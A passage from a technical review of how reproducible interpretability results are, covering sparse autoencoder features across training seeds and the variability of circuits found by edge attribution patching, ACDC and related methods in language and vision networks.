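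The control group is a serious weakness. According to the paper, the team ablated "all" non-universal neurons. That would mean setting about 34,800 of GPT-2 Small's 36,864 MLP neurons to zero, and it is hard to believe that the network would predict almost as well without them. If the team instead ablated a smaller sample, the result depends on how many neurons it contained and how active they were, and the paper gives neither figure. Setting a neuron to zero also changes the output more if that neuron is usually far from zero, whether or not other networks share it. A fairer control would use the same number of non-universal neurons from the same layers, with similar average activity.

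Even a well-controlled result would hold only on average. Two networks can store the same information in different combinations of neurons, and each would then depend on neurons that the other lacks.

### What happens when only the SAE is retrained

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is why researchers use SAEs to look for directions that are easier to interpret. For an activation vector $h$, an SAE calculates

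$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines how strongly each feature responds to the input. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the responses to zero, and in a TopK SAE it keeps only the $k$ largest. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds one direction per feature, and the reconstruction $\hat h$ is the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by its response in $z$. Training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible.

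Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights. To compare two SAEs, they paired each feature in one with a feature in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this pairing once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

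Two SAEs trained with different seeds on the language model Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared only 30% of their features. For SAEs with about 33,000 features on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, the share was 42%. Across nine seeds of the Pythia SAE, about 35% of the features in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight. This 35% figure had fallen slowly as Paulo and Belrose added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

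Some of the features without a counterpart had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Given this description, a language model predicted with 86.5% accuracy which passages would activate the feature, but the feature's closest match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up a network's activations, rather than a complete list of the features the network uses.

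How much the features of SAEs trained from different seeds overlap depends on how researchers build and train the SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap when they allowed more features to be active at once, and more overlap with longer training. SAEs with a lasso-type penalty on the activations were more stable than TopK SAEs. Wider SAEs usually overlapped less. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that the share of features with a match in another seed fell from 91.8% with 512 features to 54.5% with 32,768, although the wider SAE also had twice as many active features.

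### Reappearance across 96 SAEs

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured recurrence for each feature and then tested it by ablation. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the activations of GPT-2 at layer 7. Each SAE had 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time, and learned from a billion tokens in the same order, so the SAEs differed only in their starting weights. For each feature $i$ in one SAE, the team calculated how many of the other $B=95$ SAEs contained a similar direction:

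$$\hat p_i=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B} I\Big\{\max_j\cos\big(e_i,\,e_j^{(b)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}$$

where $e_i$ is the feature's decoder direction and $e_j^{(b)}$ is the direction of feature $j$ in SAE $b$. This is a selection frequency across seeds, so it covers only new SAEs on the same network and data.

The threshold of 0.7 is far above chance, since the best match among 16,384 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.14. But two directions with a cosine of 0.7 can still differ considerably, because they share only 49% of their squared length. Gerasimov and colleagues let several features share a partner, and found nearly the same set of matched features when they required one-to-one pairs.

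A feature counted as stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the 95 other SAEs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%, or no more than four. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. The average reappearance rate was about 75%.

The two groups also responded to different kinds of text. Language models described many unstable features in terms of spelling, such as words that start with "Tro". Stable features more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles, such as reflexive pronouns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. GPT-5 could sort 100 features into the two groups with 88% accuracy using only the descriptions.

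To compare the groups' importance, the team masked features, setting their responses to zero and leaving the rest of the SAE unchanged. Unstable features fire less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the team masked $4N$ unstable features for every $N$ stable ones. They drew both sets at random, ten times for each $N$, and measured two effects.

One was explained variance, the share of the variation in GPT-2's activations that the SAE reproduces:

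$$\text{EV}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h_{\text{masked}}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. With no features masked, it was 0.892. Masking $4N$ unstable features lowered it only slightly, while masking $N$ stable ones lowered it much more.

To measure the other effect, they replaced GPT-2's own activations at layer 7 with the masked reconstruction, ran the remaining layers, and computed the next-token loss. Removing many unstable features again did only modest damage, while removing far fewer stable ones did much more. Masking also shortens the reconstructed vector, which could disturb later layers regardless of what information it removes, so the team ran a second version that restored the vector's original length.

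Features that recur more often therefore tend to matter more in this network, at least when they are masked in groups. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs from the features that reappeared most often across runs. After brief training on about 2 million tokens, these SAEs had nearly the same explained variance as the originals. SAEs built from the features that reappeared least did worse than an SAE trained from random starting weights on the same number of tokens.

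### Rare firing and the SAE's own objective

A feature that fires on fewer tokens has fewer chances to affect the average loss, even if it matters a great deal when it fires. The $4N$ rule more than compensates for this. At the average firing rates, masking four unstable features removes $4\times0.18/0.44$, or about 1.6, times as many activations as masking one stable feature. Masking the unstable features still did less damage, so the number of activations cannot explain the gap.

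Stable features might matter more partly because some of them respond much more strongly than any unstable ones, and the squared error grows with the square of the response. The study did not match individual features on both frequency and strength, so it cannot show that a stable and an unstable feature with the same activity would differ in importance.

Whether a feature recurs depends on more than how often it fires. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on neural networks' internal workings, notes that features that fire often and have clear meanings tend to be stable, while rare ones vary. Paulo and Belrose found that the rarest features usually had no counterpart in other SAEs, but that many unmatched features fired more often than those with a counterpart in every SAE.

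The result for explained variance is also partly expected, because every SAE is trained to reduce reconstruction error, so most seeds will probably find a direction that reduces it a lot. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave more weight in the training objective to directions in which GPT-2's activations vary little, fewer features were unstable, but the SAE explained much less of the total variance. Next-token loss is a better test because the SAE was not trained on it, although a direction that carries much of the variance is also more likely to affect later layers.

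Changing the sparsity rule can make more features recur without making the SAE more accurate. In a lasso-type SAE with about the same number of active features, only 0.3% of features were unstable, compared with 9.8% for TopK, but explained variance was lower (0.833 versus 0.892). Longer training did not eliminate unstable features, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

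### Redundant features

Ablating one feature at a time can understate the importance of a group. Suppose an SAE reconstructs an activation perfectly and two of its active features each add 1 in the same direction. Removing either one leaves a squared error of 1, but removing both leaves $2^2=4$, twice the sum of the separate effects. Later layers can also hide redundancy, for instance if either of two signals is enough to produce the same output.

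Gerasimov and colleagues partly addressed this problem by masking features in groups. With a small $N$, though, a random draw may leave a feature's near-duplicates in place. The SAE has about 1,600 unstable features, so the test would remove all of them only when $N$ reached about 400. It would then compare the whole unstable group with about 5% of the stable features.

Masking also works more like permutation importance than like LOCO, because the team did not retrain the SAE and other features could not take over the role of the masked ones.

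### Unstable features in a stable subspace

A feature may fail to recur because each SAE divides up the same information differently. Suppose the activations in some part of a network vary in four dimensions. One SAE might describe them with the directions $(1,0,0,0)$, $(0,1,0,0)$, $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,0,1)$. Another might use

$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$$

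Every direction in the first set has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every direction in the second. These are all below the 0.7 threshold, so all four features have a reappearance rate of zero, even though both sets span the same four-dimensional space. This resembles vote splitting among correlated inputs, except that the alternatives an SAE can learn are different sets of axes rather than near-copies.

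Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. Unstable features occupied about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, while an equal number of stable features occupied about 620. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also accounted for most of the variation among other SAEs' unstable features. Some overlap is inevitable with subspaces this large, since a random 500-dimensional subspace would contain about 65% of a vector's squared length on average.

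In another, more convincing test, they trained a simple classifier to recognise which features of one SAE reappeared in no other run, using only each feature's direction. It worked almost as well on a different SAE, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.73. Calling every feature unstable would score less than 0.2. Unstable features therefore lie in similar regions in different SAEs.

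The team also made artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained from different seeds found the 80 almost perfectly every time. The other 20 were just as real, but their reappearance rate was only about 0.25 because many different sets of directions could describe the plane.

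The masking test does not control for this. It compares individual features with others drawn at random, and does not remove the subspace that the unstable features together span. An experiment could project that subspace out of GPT-2's activations and compare the damage with that from removing an equally large subspace of stable features. The two subspaces would overlap, however, because their dimensions add up to more than the 768 available. Gerasimov and colleagues treat unstable features as more than noise. When they briefly retrained an SAE made of frequently reappearing features, some of those features moved towards directions that reappear less often, which suggests that these directions help with reconstruction.

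### Whether a matched feature does the same thing

All these frequencies rest on matching directions, and features with the same direction can respond to different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested matches by their effects in two vision networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Each network cuts an image into patches and computes a vector for every patch. Li ablated a feature in one SAE, then separately ablated its match in an SAE trained from another seed, and compared the resulting changes in the network's output. If $\delta$ is the change from the feature and $\delta'$ the change from its match, the output error is

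$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}$$

summed over a set of images. The error is 0 if the two ablations have the same effect and 1 if ablating the match has none. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which allows a match whose effect points the same way but is half as large.

In each of three settings, Li sampled 128 features from each of five SAEs. Pairing each feature with its match in each of the other four SAEs gave 2,560 pairs per setting. The table also gives the number of strong matches, meaning pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions.

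| Network and layer | Pairs that pass | Strong matches | Strong matches that pass | Features that pass in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 512 | 59% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 1,338 | 79% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, SAEs half as wide | 70% | 2,016 | 89% | 368 of 640 |

The low figure for layer 6 is partly due to the matching method, which pairs every feature with another even if nothing similar exists. But 208 of the 512 strong matches in that setting also failed. Passing is far from random, since no pair passed when Li shuffled the matches among the trained features or used features from SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random.

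To separate direction from function completely, Li also copied each SAE, kept every decoder direction, and reassigned the encoder directions, which determine when each feature responds. Every feature then had a partner with a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed.

Li gives a formula for the error at the layer where the ablation takes place, before later layers process the change:

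$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine of the two decoder directions, $\rho$ measures how similarly the features respond across image patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. The best possible ratio is $r=c\rho$, which leaves an error of $1-(c\rho)^2$. To bring this down to 0.25, $c\rho$ must be at least 0.87. A pair with a cosine of 0.7 would have an error of at least 0.51 even if both features always responded in exactly the same places.

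Meeting the common threshold of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that two features do the same thing. Li got much better results with a stricter rule, which required a cosine of at least 0.96 for the decoder directions and 0.71 for the encoder directions. In every setting, at least 98% of the pairs that met both thresholds passed the output test. But the rule missed some pairs that pass the test, including 53 of the 304 at DINOv2 layer 6.

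This makes Gerasimov and colleagues' reappearance rates weaker evidence about function, because they used a threshold of 0.7 on decoder directions alone. Some of their stable features may have different effects in different SAEs. But their masking result does not depend on features having the same effect across SAEs, because they measured each group's effect within a single SAE.

Two features can make similar changes at a layer that later layers turn into different changes at the output. Li found one pair with a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451, and the disagreement persisted on a new set of images. Such cases were rare, and the layer error correctly predicted the result of the output test for about 99% of pairs. At DINOv2 layer 6, comparing the features at the layer added 0.01 seconds per pair, while running the later layers for the output test added about 1.1 seconds.

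Li also tested whether several features in the second SAE could together replace one in the first. Even a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features, fitted to the original feature's contribution, raised the number of passing pairs only from 304 to 345 at DINOv2 layer 6. Among pairs that were not strong matches, it made at most 11 failing pairs pass in any setting. Two SAEs may share a reproducible subspace, but if their features respond to different patches, no fixed combination of features in one has to reproduce a feature of the other. Li studied vision networks and lasso-type SAEs, so the result may not carry over to GPT-2.

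The features that passed in all four other SAEs usually reconstructed more of the layer's variance than random sets of the same number of features. They did better than all 200 random sets in all five SAEs at DINOv2 layer 6, and in four of five at SigLIP layer 11. In the setting with the most passing features, they did so in only one of five SAEs, and in two others they did worse than most of the random sets. The link between recurrence and importance therefore varies even among SAEs trained by the same recipe. The random sets were not matched for how often or how strongly their features fired.

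### SAEs on networks with random weights

A recurring feature often seems more convincing if it has a clear interpretation. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how much an interpretation proves by training SAEs on Pythia language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version kept the trained vectors that represent each token at the input, while others randomised those as well or used the network's weights from before training.

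A language model described each sampled feature based on examples of text that activated it. A model then used the description to judge whether marks in new passages correctly showed where the feature was active. In many settings, especially with the larger networks, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control that gave a token a new random vector every time it appeared.

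A random network can give interpretable features because it keeps some of the structure of its input. Suppose an input is $h=Dz$, where $z$ contains a few active concepts and $D$ their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wh=(WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the same few concepts are active, so an SAE may still recover those concepts. Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random networks can also make inputs look sparser than they were. They leave open which of the two effects explains their results.

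The one clear difference Heap and colleagues found was that features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every layer, while features in trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A high average interpretability score therefore cannot establish that a network learned the features, and a plausible description alone gives little support to a recurring feature. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained networks.

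When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights instead of a trained one, the share of stable features collapsed across a wide range of matching thresholds, although many features still had convincing descriptions. This is good evidence that the stable features of the trained GPT-2 depend on what it learned, and not just on its architecture or the text. It does not show how much any one of these features contributes to the output.

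Features may also be useful without recurring. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns were limited to random values. The random versions scored 0.73 on a test of causal editing, which changes a network's behaviour through its features, and the fully trained SAEs scored 0.72. Random directions would differ between seeds, so almost none would pass a matching threshold of 0.7.

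## How often a connection reappears when circuit discovery is repeated

A circuit is a small set of a network's internal connections that can carry out one task, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. To test a circuit, researchers repeat the search on the same network with other prompts, seeds or settings. The share of the resulting circuits that contain a given connection is its *edge inclusion frequency*. This measures how reliably a method finds the connection in one network, not whether another network would learn it.

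### How edge attribution patching finds a circuit

Most language models are transformers. They consist mainly of attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each word separately. Every component adds its output to a shared running total that later components take as input. An edge is the connection from one component's output to a later component's input.

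Edge attribution patching, or EAP, scores all the edges at once:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in what matters for the task, such as "The book on the table" and "The books on the table".
2. Run the network on both prompts and record the activations that each edge carries.
3. Choose a measure of the output, such as the probability of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs, and calculate its gradient: how fast it would change if an edge's activation changed slightly.
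4. Multiply each edge's gradient by the difference between its two activations.
5. Average these scores over many pairs and keep the edges with the largest absolute averages.

The score estimates how much the output would change if the edge carried its activation from the altered prompt. Researchers can measure this effect exactly by swapping the activation, but that takes a separate run for every edge. To check a finished circuit, they run the network on the original prompt while holding all edges outside the circuit at their activations from the altered prompt. The circuit is *faithful* if the network still behaves much as before.

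### How much circuits change with the prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much circuits depend on the sample of prompts. They tested GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three standard tasks. For each combination of model and task, they drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and used each sample to search for a circuit with EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP.

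The average Jaccard overlap between two circuits (the number of edges in both divided by the number in either) was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 72% of their edges. The average circuit error was 0.440, so the circuits gave a different answer from the full network on 44% of prompts.

Circuits overlapped more when the prompts were newly generated (0.790) or paraphrased (0.799) than when they were bootstrapped. The bootstrap therefore seems to overstate how much circuits would change with new prompts, just as it underestimated how often a selection method would find the right variables in simulated health data. Circuit error was also lower, at 0.300 for new prompts and 0.150 for paraphrases. But the paraphrasing test left out verb agreement, a task on which circuits in one Llama model had errors of about 0.75, so its average is not comparable with the others.

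The circuits in that Llama model had only 3 to 33 edges, so a single edge can change the overlap a lot. For example, two three-edge circuits that share two edges have an overlap of only 0.5.

Méloux and colleagues traced part of the variation to differences in an edge's effect between prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the exact effect typically varied by about half its mean. EAP scores often varied by more than their mean, so the approximation added noise. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce these figures to about 5% and 10% of the mean. If many edges have similar scores, that is still enough to change which ones pass the cut-off, as happened with the breast-cancer genes.

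The circuit found also depended on EAP's settings. One task is to complete a sentence such as "Jessica and Rachel went to the garden. Rachel gave a drink to" with the right name. In the same Llama model, one variant of EAP found a nine-edge circuit for this task that shared only one edge with the six-edge circuit most typical of the seven variants tested.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. They also distinguish instability from *non-identifiability*, where several circuits explain the behaviour equally well even with unlimited data. More prompts or better scores could reduce instability, but they would not show which of several equally good circuits is right.

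### Where the variance comes from

In EAP-IG, the input moves from the altered prompt to the original in $K$ small steps. The method averages the gradient over the steps and multiplies it by the total change in the edge's activation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a method called CEAP that multiplies each gradient by the change in activation during that step. For an activation $a^k$ and gradient $g_k$ after $k$ steps, the two scores are

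$$\text{EAP-IG: }\;\frac{a^K-a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}g_k\qquad\qquad\text{CEAP: }\;\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}g_k\,(a^{k+1}-a^k)$$

Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and to 1 in the second. The output rises at a rate of 1 until the activation reaches 0.9, then stays flat, so the edge's real effect is 0.9. CEAP gives $1\times0.9+0\times0.1=0.9$, while EAP-IG gives $\tfrac12(1+0)=0.5$. A second edge with a constant gradient of 0.6 and the same total change in activation scores 0.6 under both methods. EAP-IG therefore ranks the weaker edge first. Wu and colleagues prove that this misranking cannot occur with CEAP when the output is a sum of separate contributions.

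The comparison of CEAP and EAP-IG covered four language models and three tasks, with four samples of 1,000 prompts drawn from about 10,000 for each task. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another more than EAP-IG's did, or about as much. The two methods' circuits were about equally faithful, meaning they reproduced the network's behaviour about equally well.

With better scoring, circuits still differed between sentence patterns. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 Small. The sentence patterns fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. An edge's inclusion frequency can therefore depend on the mix of sentence patterns the analyst chooses, much as the frequency of the gene HMGCS2 depended on the grid of penalties.

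These differences can affect what an intervention does. In one case, Wu and colleagues used a circuit found on one sentence to push the network towards plural verbs on another, but the network shifted towards singular verbs instead. They conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways.

They consider a third kind of variation mostly harmless. A circuit can be faithful on average but score very poorly on individual prompts, because the usual score divides the circuit's error by the size of the full network's response. If that response is 0.001, an error of 0.02 gives a score of 20, even though the circuit and the network behave almost identically.

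### Whether recurring edges do the work

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested both how often edges recur and how well the network performs with them. They used a simple copying task in which each prompt contains five tokens, a target token, ten distracting tokens and then the first five again, and the network has to produce the target. All the tokens in a prompt are about equally common in the network's training data.

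The team sorted tokens into four frequency bands, each with 703 tokens and the same mix of word lengths. A fifth condition drew tokens from all four bands, favouring common ones. For each condition, they searched for a circuit three times, using new tokens and prompts each time. They repeated this in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, producing 75 circuits in total.

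They used ACDC, a slower method than EAP that tests edges one at a time and removes each one if the network's output hardly changes without it. ACDC's circuits were much more accurate here. In the largest model, they reached 88% accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size reached 2%.

Circuits differed both within and between bands. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three searches for the same condition. Yet in every model, circuits tested on prompts from another search in the same band had 99.0% to 101.7% of their original accuracy.

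The team then grouped the edges by how many of the five conditions they appeared in. *Universal* edges appeared in all five, and 57–82% of them also appeared in all three repeated searches, compared with about 1% of the edges found in only one condition. The table shows the network's accuracy with the universal edges alone, the percentage points gained by adding other edges from one condition's circuit, and the accuracy of the complete circuits.

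| Model parameters | Universal edges alone | Gain on the same condition | Gain on the other conditions | Gain from equally many random edges | Complete circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 30% | 12.2 | 9.9 | 1.4 | 42% |
| 160 million | 62% | 30.4 | 28.2 | 2.8 | 92% |
| 410 million | 51% | 45.0 | 43.4 | 2.4 | 96% |
| 1 billion | 42% | 51.3 | 48.5 | 2.7 | 93% |
| 1.4 billion | 12% | 75.6 | 73.3 | 1.0 | 88% |

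Bayat Makou and colleagues say the added edges were those found in only one condition, but the test most likely added all of a circuit's non-universal edges. In every model, the gain equals the whole gap between the universal edges and the complete circuit, and elsewhere they report that single-condition edges add almost nothing. If it did add them all, the test shows that complete circuits work across conditions, but not what the single-condition edges contribute.

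Another test separates the groups better. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the universal edges and the complete circuit. Edges found in only one or two conditions added almost nothing further, and the single-condition edges alone gave 0% accuracy.

The most widely shared edges are therefore enough to do the task. But this test added the groups in order, starting with the most widely shared, so the rarer edges could only contribute what was still missing. Their 0% accuracy when tested alone is also weak evidence that they don't matter, because part of a route may carry no signal without the rest.

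### Why an edge can matter without recurring

Suppose the network can copy a token by either of two routes. ACDC can remove whichever route it tests first, because the other still works, but it must then keep the other. If small differences between prompts determine which route survives, each may appear in half of the circuits. Removing one route from the full network would have little effect on copying, but removing both would stop it. An irrelevant edge would rarely survive in any circuit.

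This is vote splitting again, and it could explain the results for the largest model. If each of five circuits keeps one of two routes at random, all five keep the same one only 1/16 of the time, so the universal edges would usually include neither route. But one route always appears in at least three of the five circuits, so a majority rule would always keep a working route. With three or more alternatives, even a majority rule could miss them all.

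Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping only the edges found in most of the runs. With three searches, this raised accuracy by about five percentage points. They caution that an edge may still contribute to its own circuit even if other working circuits lack it.

The universal edges also fit what researchers already knew about copying. Earlier work had identified *induction heads*, which find an earlier match and copy what followed it, and heads that attend to the previous token. In the largest model, all 25 heads that attended from the final position to the answer belonged to the universal part. But the team identified these heads by where they attend rather than by removing them one by one.

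In the largest model, circuits found on rarer tokens scored 92.1% on common tokens, while circuits found on common tokens scored 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, because the rarer-token circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-token circuits.

Counting components instead of edges would have hidden much of this. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of a component if the circuit includes at least one of them. Under this looser test, the universal part of the largest model scored about 97% instead of 12%.

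The team also checked that their method could detect real differences. They trained small networks to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. Using the method, they found that these circuits differed in both structure and function. A smaller test on verb agreement in the Pythia models agreed with the copying results. Both Pythia tests concern how common the words are, so they do not contradict Wu and colleagues' finding that different sentence patterns use different circuits.

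### Recurring edges in vision networks

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, adapted ACDC to networks that classify images. For each of ten classes, such as churches or golf balls, they searched for the circuit 20 times, using a different set of 128 images each time. For a given class, 34.5% of edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs. This is presumably a percentage of the edges found at least once, since a circuit can contain less than a tenth of the network's edges.

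Circuits for the same class had an overlap of 0.6 to 0.8, and the overlap rose steadily as the team increased the number of images from 8 to 128. Most edges from attention heads appeared in fewer than half of the runs. Żukowska and colleagues see this as a sign that the network has several partly overlapping ways to recognise a class.

Some networks misclassify a picture when someone writes a misleading word on it. The team also found the circuits through which the word acted and subtracted the signal it added to them. They chose how strongly to subtract it so that these attacks became about 90% less successful. For large lettering, this lowered accuracy on pictures without added text only from 57.0% to 55.8%.

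In a related test, adding words about danger to captions misled the network 11.7% of the time. Intervening on weapon-related circuits reduced this to about 5%, while intervening on the same number of random edges reduced it to about 9%. The circuits therefore had a specific effect, but part of the improvement did not depend on which edges were chosen. Neither experiment compared edges found in nearly every run with those found in only a few, so the link between how often an edge is found and its causal effect remains untested in these networks.

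### Circuits that are stable by construction

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) select a circuit's components by how often a discovery method includes them. They run the method 1,000 times, deleting each example from the dataset with probability $p$ in each run. They keep a component if they can show with high confidence that its probability of being included exceeds a threshold $\tau$. In their image networks, the components are channels, groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of a picture.

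This rule guarantees that a small change to the dataset cannot overturn the vote for a component. If someone edits $r$ examples, a random sample contains none of them with probability $p^r$, so the inclusion probability can change by at most $1-p^r$. A component that starts above $\tau$ therefore keeps a majority as long as

$$r\le\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}$$

The image experiments used $\tau=0.95$ and $p=0.6$, which protects against one edit. That edit could lower a component's inclusion probability from 0.95 to 0.55, but no further. Anani and colleagues state that the circuit would not change, but their proof shows only that the component keeps a majority. At 0.55, it would fail the 0.95 threshold on a rerun.

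Some of the language experiments protect against 50 or more edits to a set of 100 prompts by deleting each prompt with a probability of 0.99. A sample then contains one prompt on average, and about 37% of samples are empty, so the results must depend on how the software handles them.

Across 40 seeds, certified circuits for 100 image classes had an average overlap of 0.973. Anani and colleagues describe the procedure as "stable by construction". High overlap is expected with 1,000 runs, because the standard error of a frequency near 0.95 is about 0.007. Only channels whose inclusion probability is very close to the threshold can pass with one seed and fail with another. Every seed also used the same 50 images per class, so the overlap mostly measures whether 1,000 runs are enough to give a stable result.

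Like the error bounds for stability selection, the overlap concerns only whether the procedure would select the same channels again, so even an overlap this high is not independent evidence that the channels matter.

Anani and colleagues therefore also measured how accurate a network is when it keeps only the circuit's channels. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, certified circuits reached 95% accuracy with 34% of the channels, ordinary circuits reached 83% with 70% of the channels, and the full network reached 78%. On photographs that other researchers had chosen because networks misclassify them, certified circuits reached 94%, ordinary circuits 60%, and the full network 7%.

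These gains are hard to interpret because the team tested each circuit only on images of its own class. A network that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on the crocodile images. A circuit may beat the full network by this much only because removing channels biased it towards its own class.

The language results avoid this problem because the correct name or year changes from prompt to prompt. On three tasks in GPT-2 Small, certified circuits matched the 100% accuracy of ordinary circuits with 38–75% fewer edges. Anani and colleagues reported the best of nine combinations of settings for each task, which favours their method.

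Certified circuits were also clearly more accurate on all five image datasets than circuits built by majority vote, which kept every channel found in more than half of the same 1,000 runs. Including channels with intermediate frequencies therefore lowered accuracy, which supports a link between frequency and usefulness. But the possible tilt towards one class affects this comparison too.

### Changing the analyst's choices

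An edge may recur only because every run used the same settings. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven settings, including the scoring method, the altered prompts, the measure of success and the seed, using only options from published software. It tested GPT-2 Small, which has 32,491 edges, on choosing the right name in sentences like the one about Jessica and Rachel. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the chosen standard.

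The median overlap between two circuits was 0.04. The mean was 0.14, about 45 times the overlap expected between two random 200-edge circuits (200 edges was the median size). But the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a 10-edge circuit can have an overlap of at most 0.001 with a 10,000-edge one. About 18% of pairs combined these two sizes, so differences in circuit size explain part of the low overlap.

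Mahale also translated each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. Each statement covered whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers, and how widely it was spread through the network. Two circuits led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers.

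Circuit discovery found some consistent structure, though its conclusions still depended heavily on the settings. Among circuits of equal size, discovered ones disagreed 27.5% of the time and random ones 42.3%. Across all sizes, size-matched random circuits disagreed less often than discovered ones (67.7% of the time), but this comparison is misleading because a large random circuit touches every component and always leads to the same statement.

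No single choice explained the disagreement. Fixing the measure of success reduced it from 73.2% to 59.4%, while fixing the seed reduced it by only 0.1 percentage points. Repeating a search with new seeds would therefore not reveal most of the uncertainty.

Mahale argues that these circuits are not interchangeable versions of one mechanism, because they did not succeed on the same prompts. Two circuits both succeeded or both failed on about 60% of prompts, which is barely more than expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.015, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

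That is weaker evidence than it seems. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time but make unrelated mistakes would have a kappa of 0, even if both carried out the task in the same way. Mahale's smallest circuits were right only about half the time, so many may not have captured the mechanism at all. The circuits in the four larger Pythia models were much more accurate, and pairs of them agreed on 78–93% of prompts.

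Mahale's study covers one model and one task. A smaller version on Pythia-160M has a published plan, but Mahale had not yet run it.
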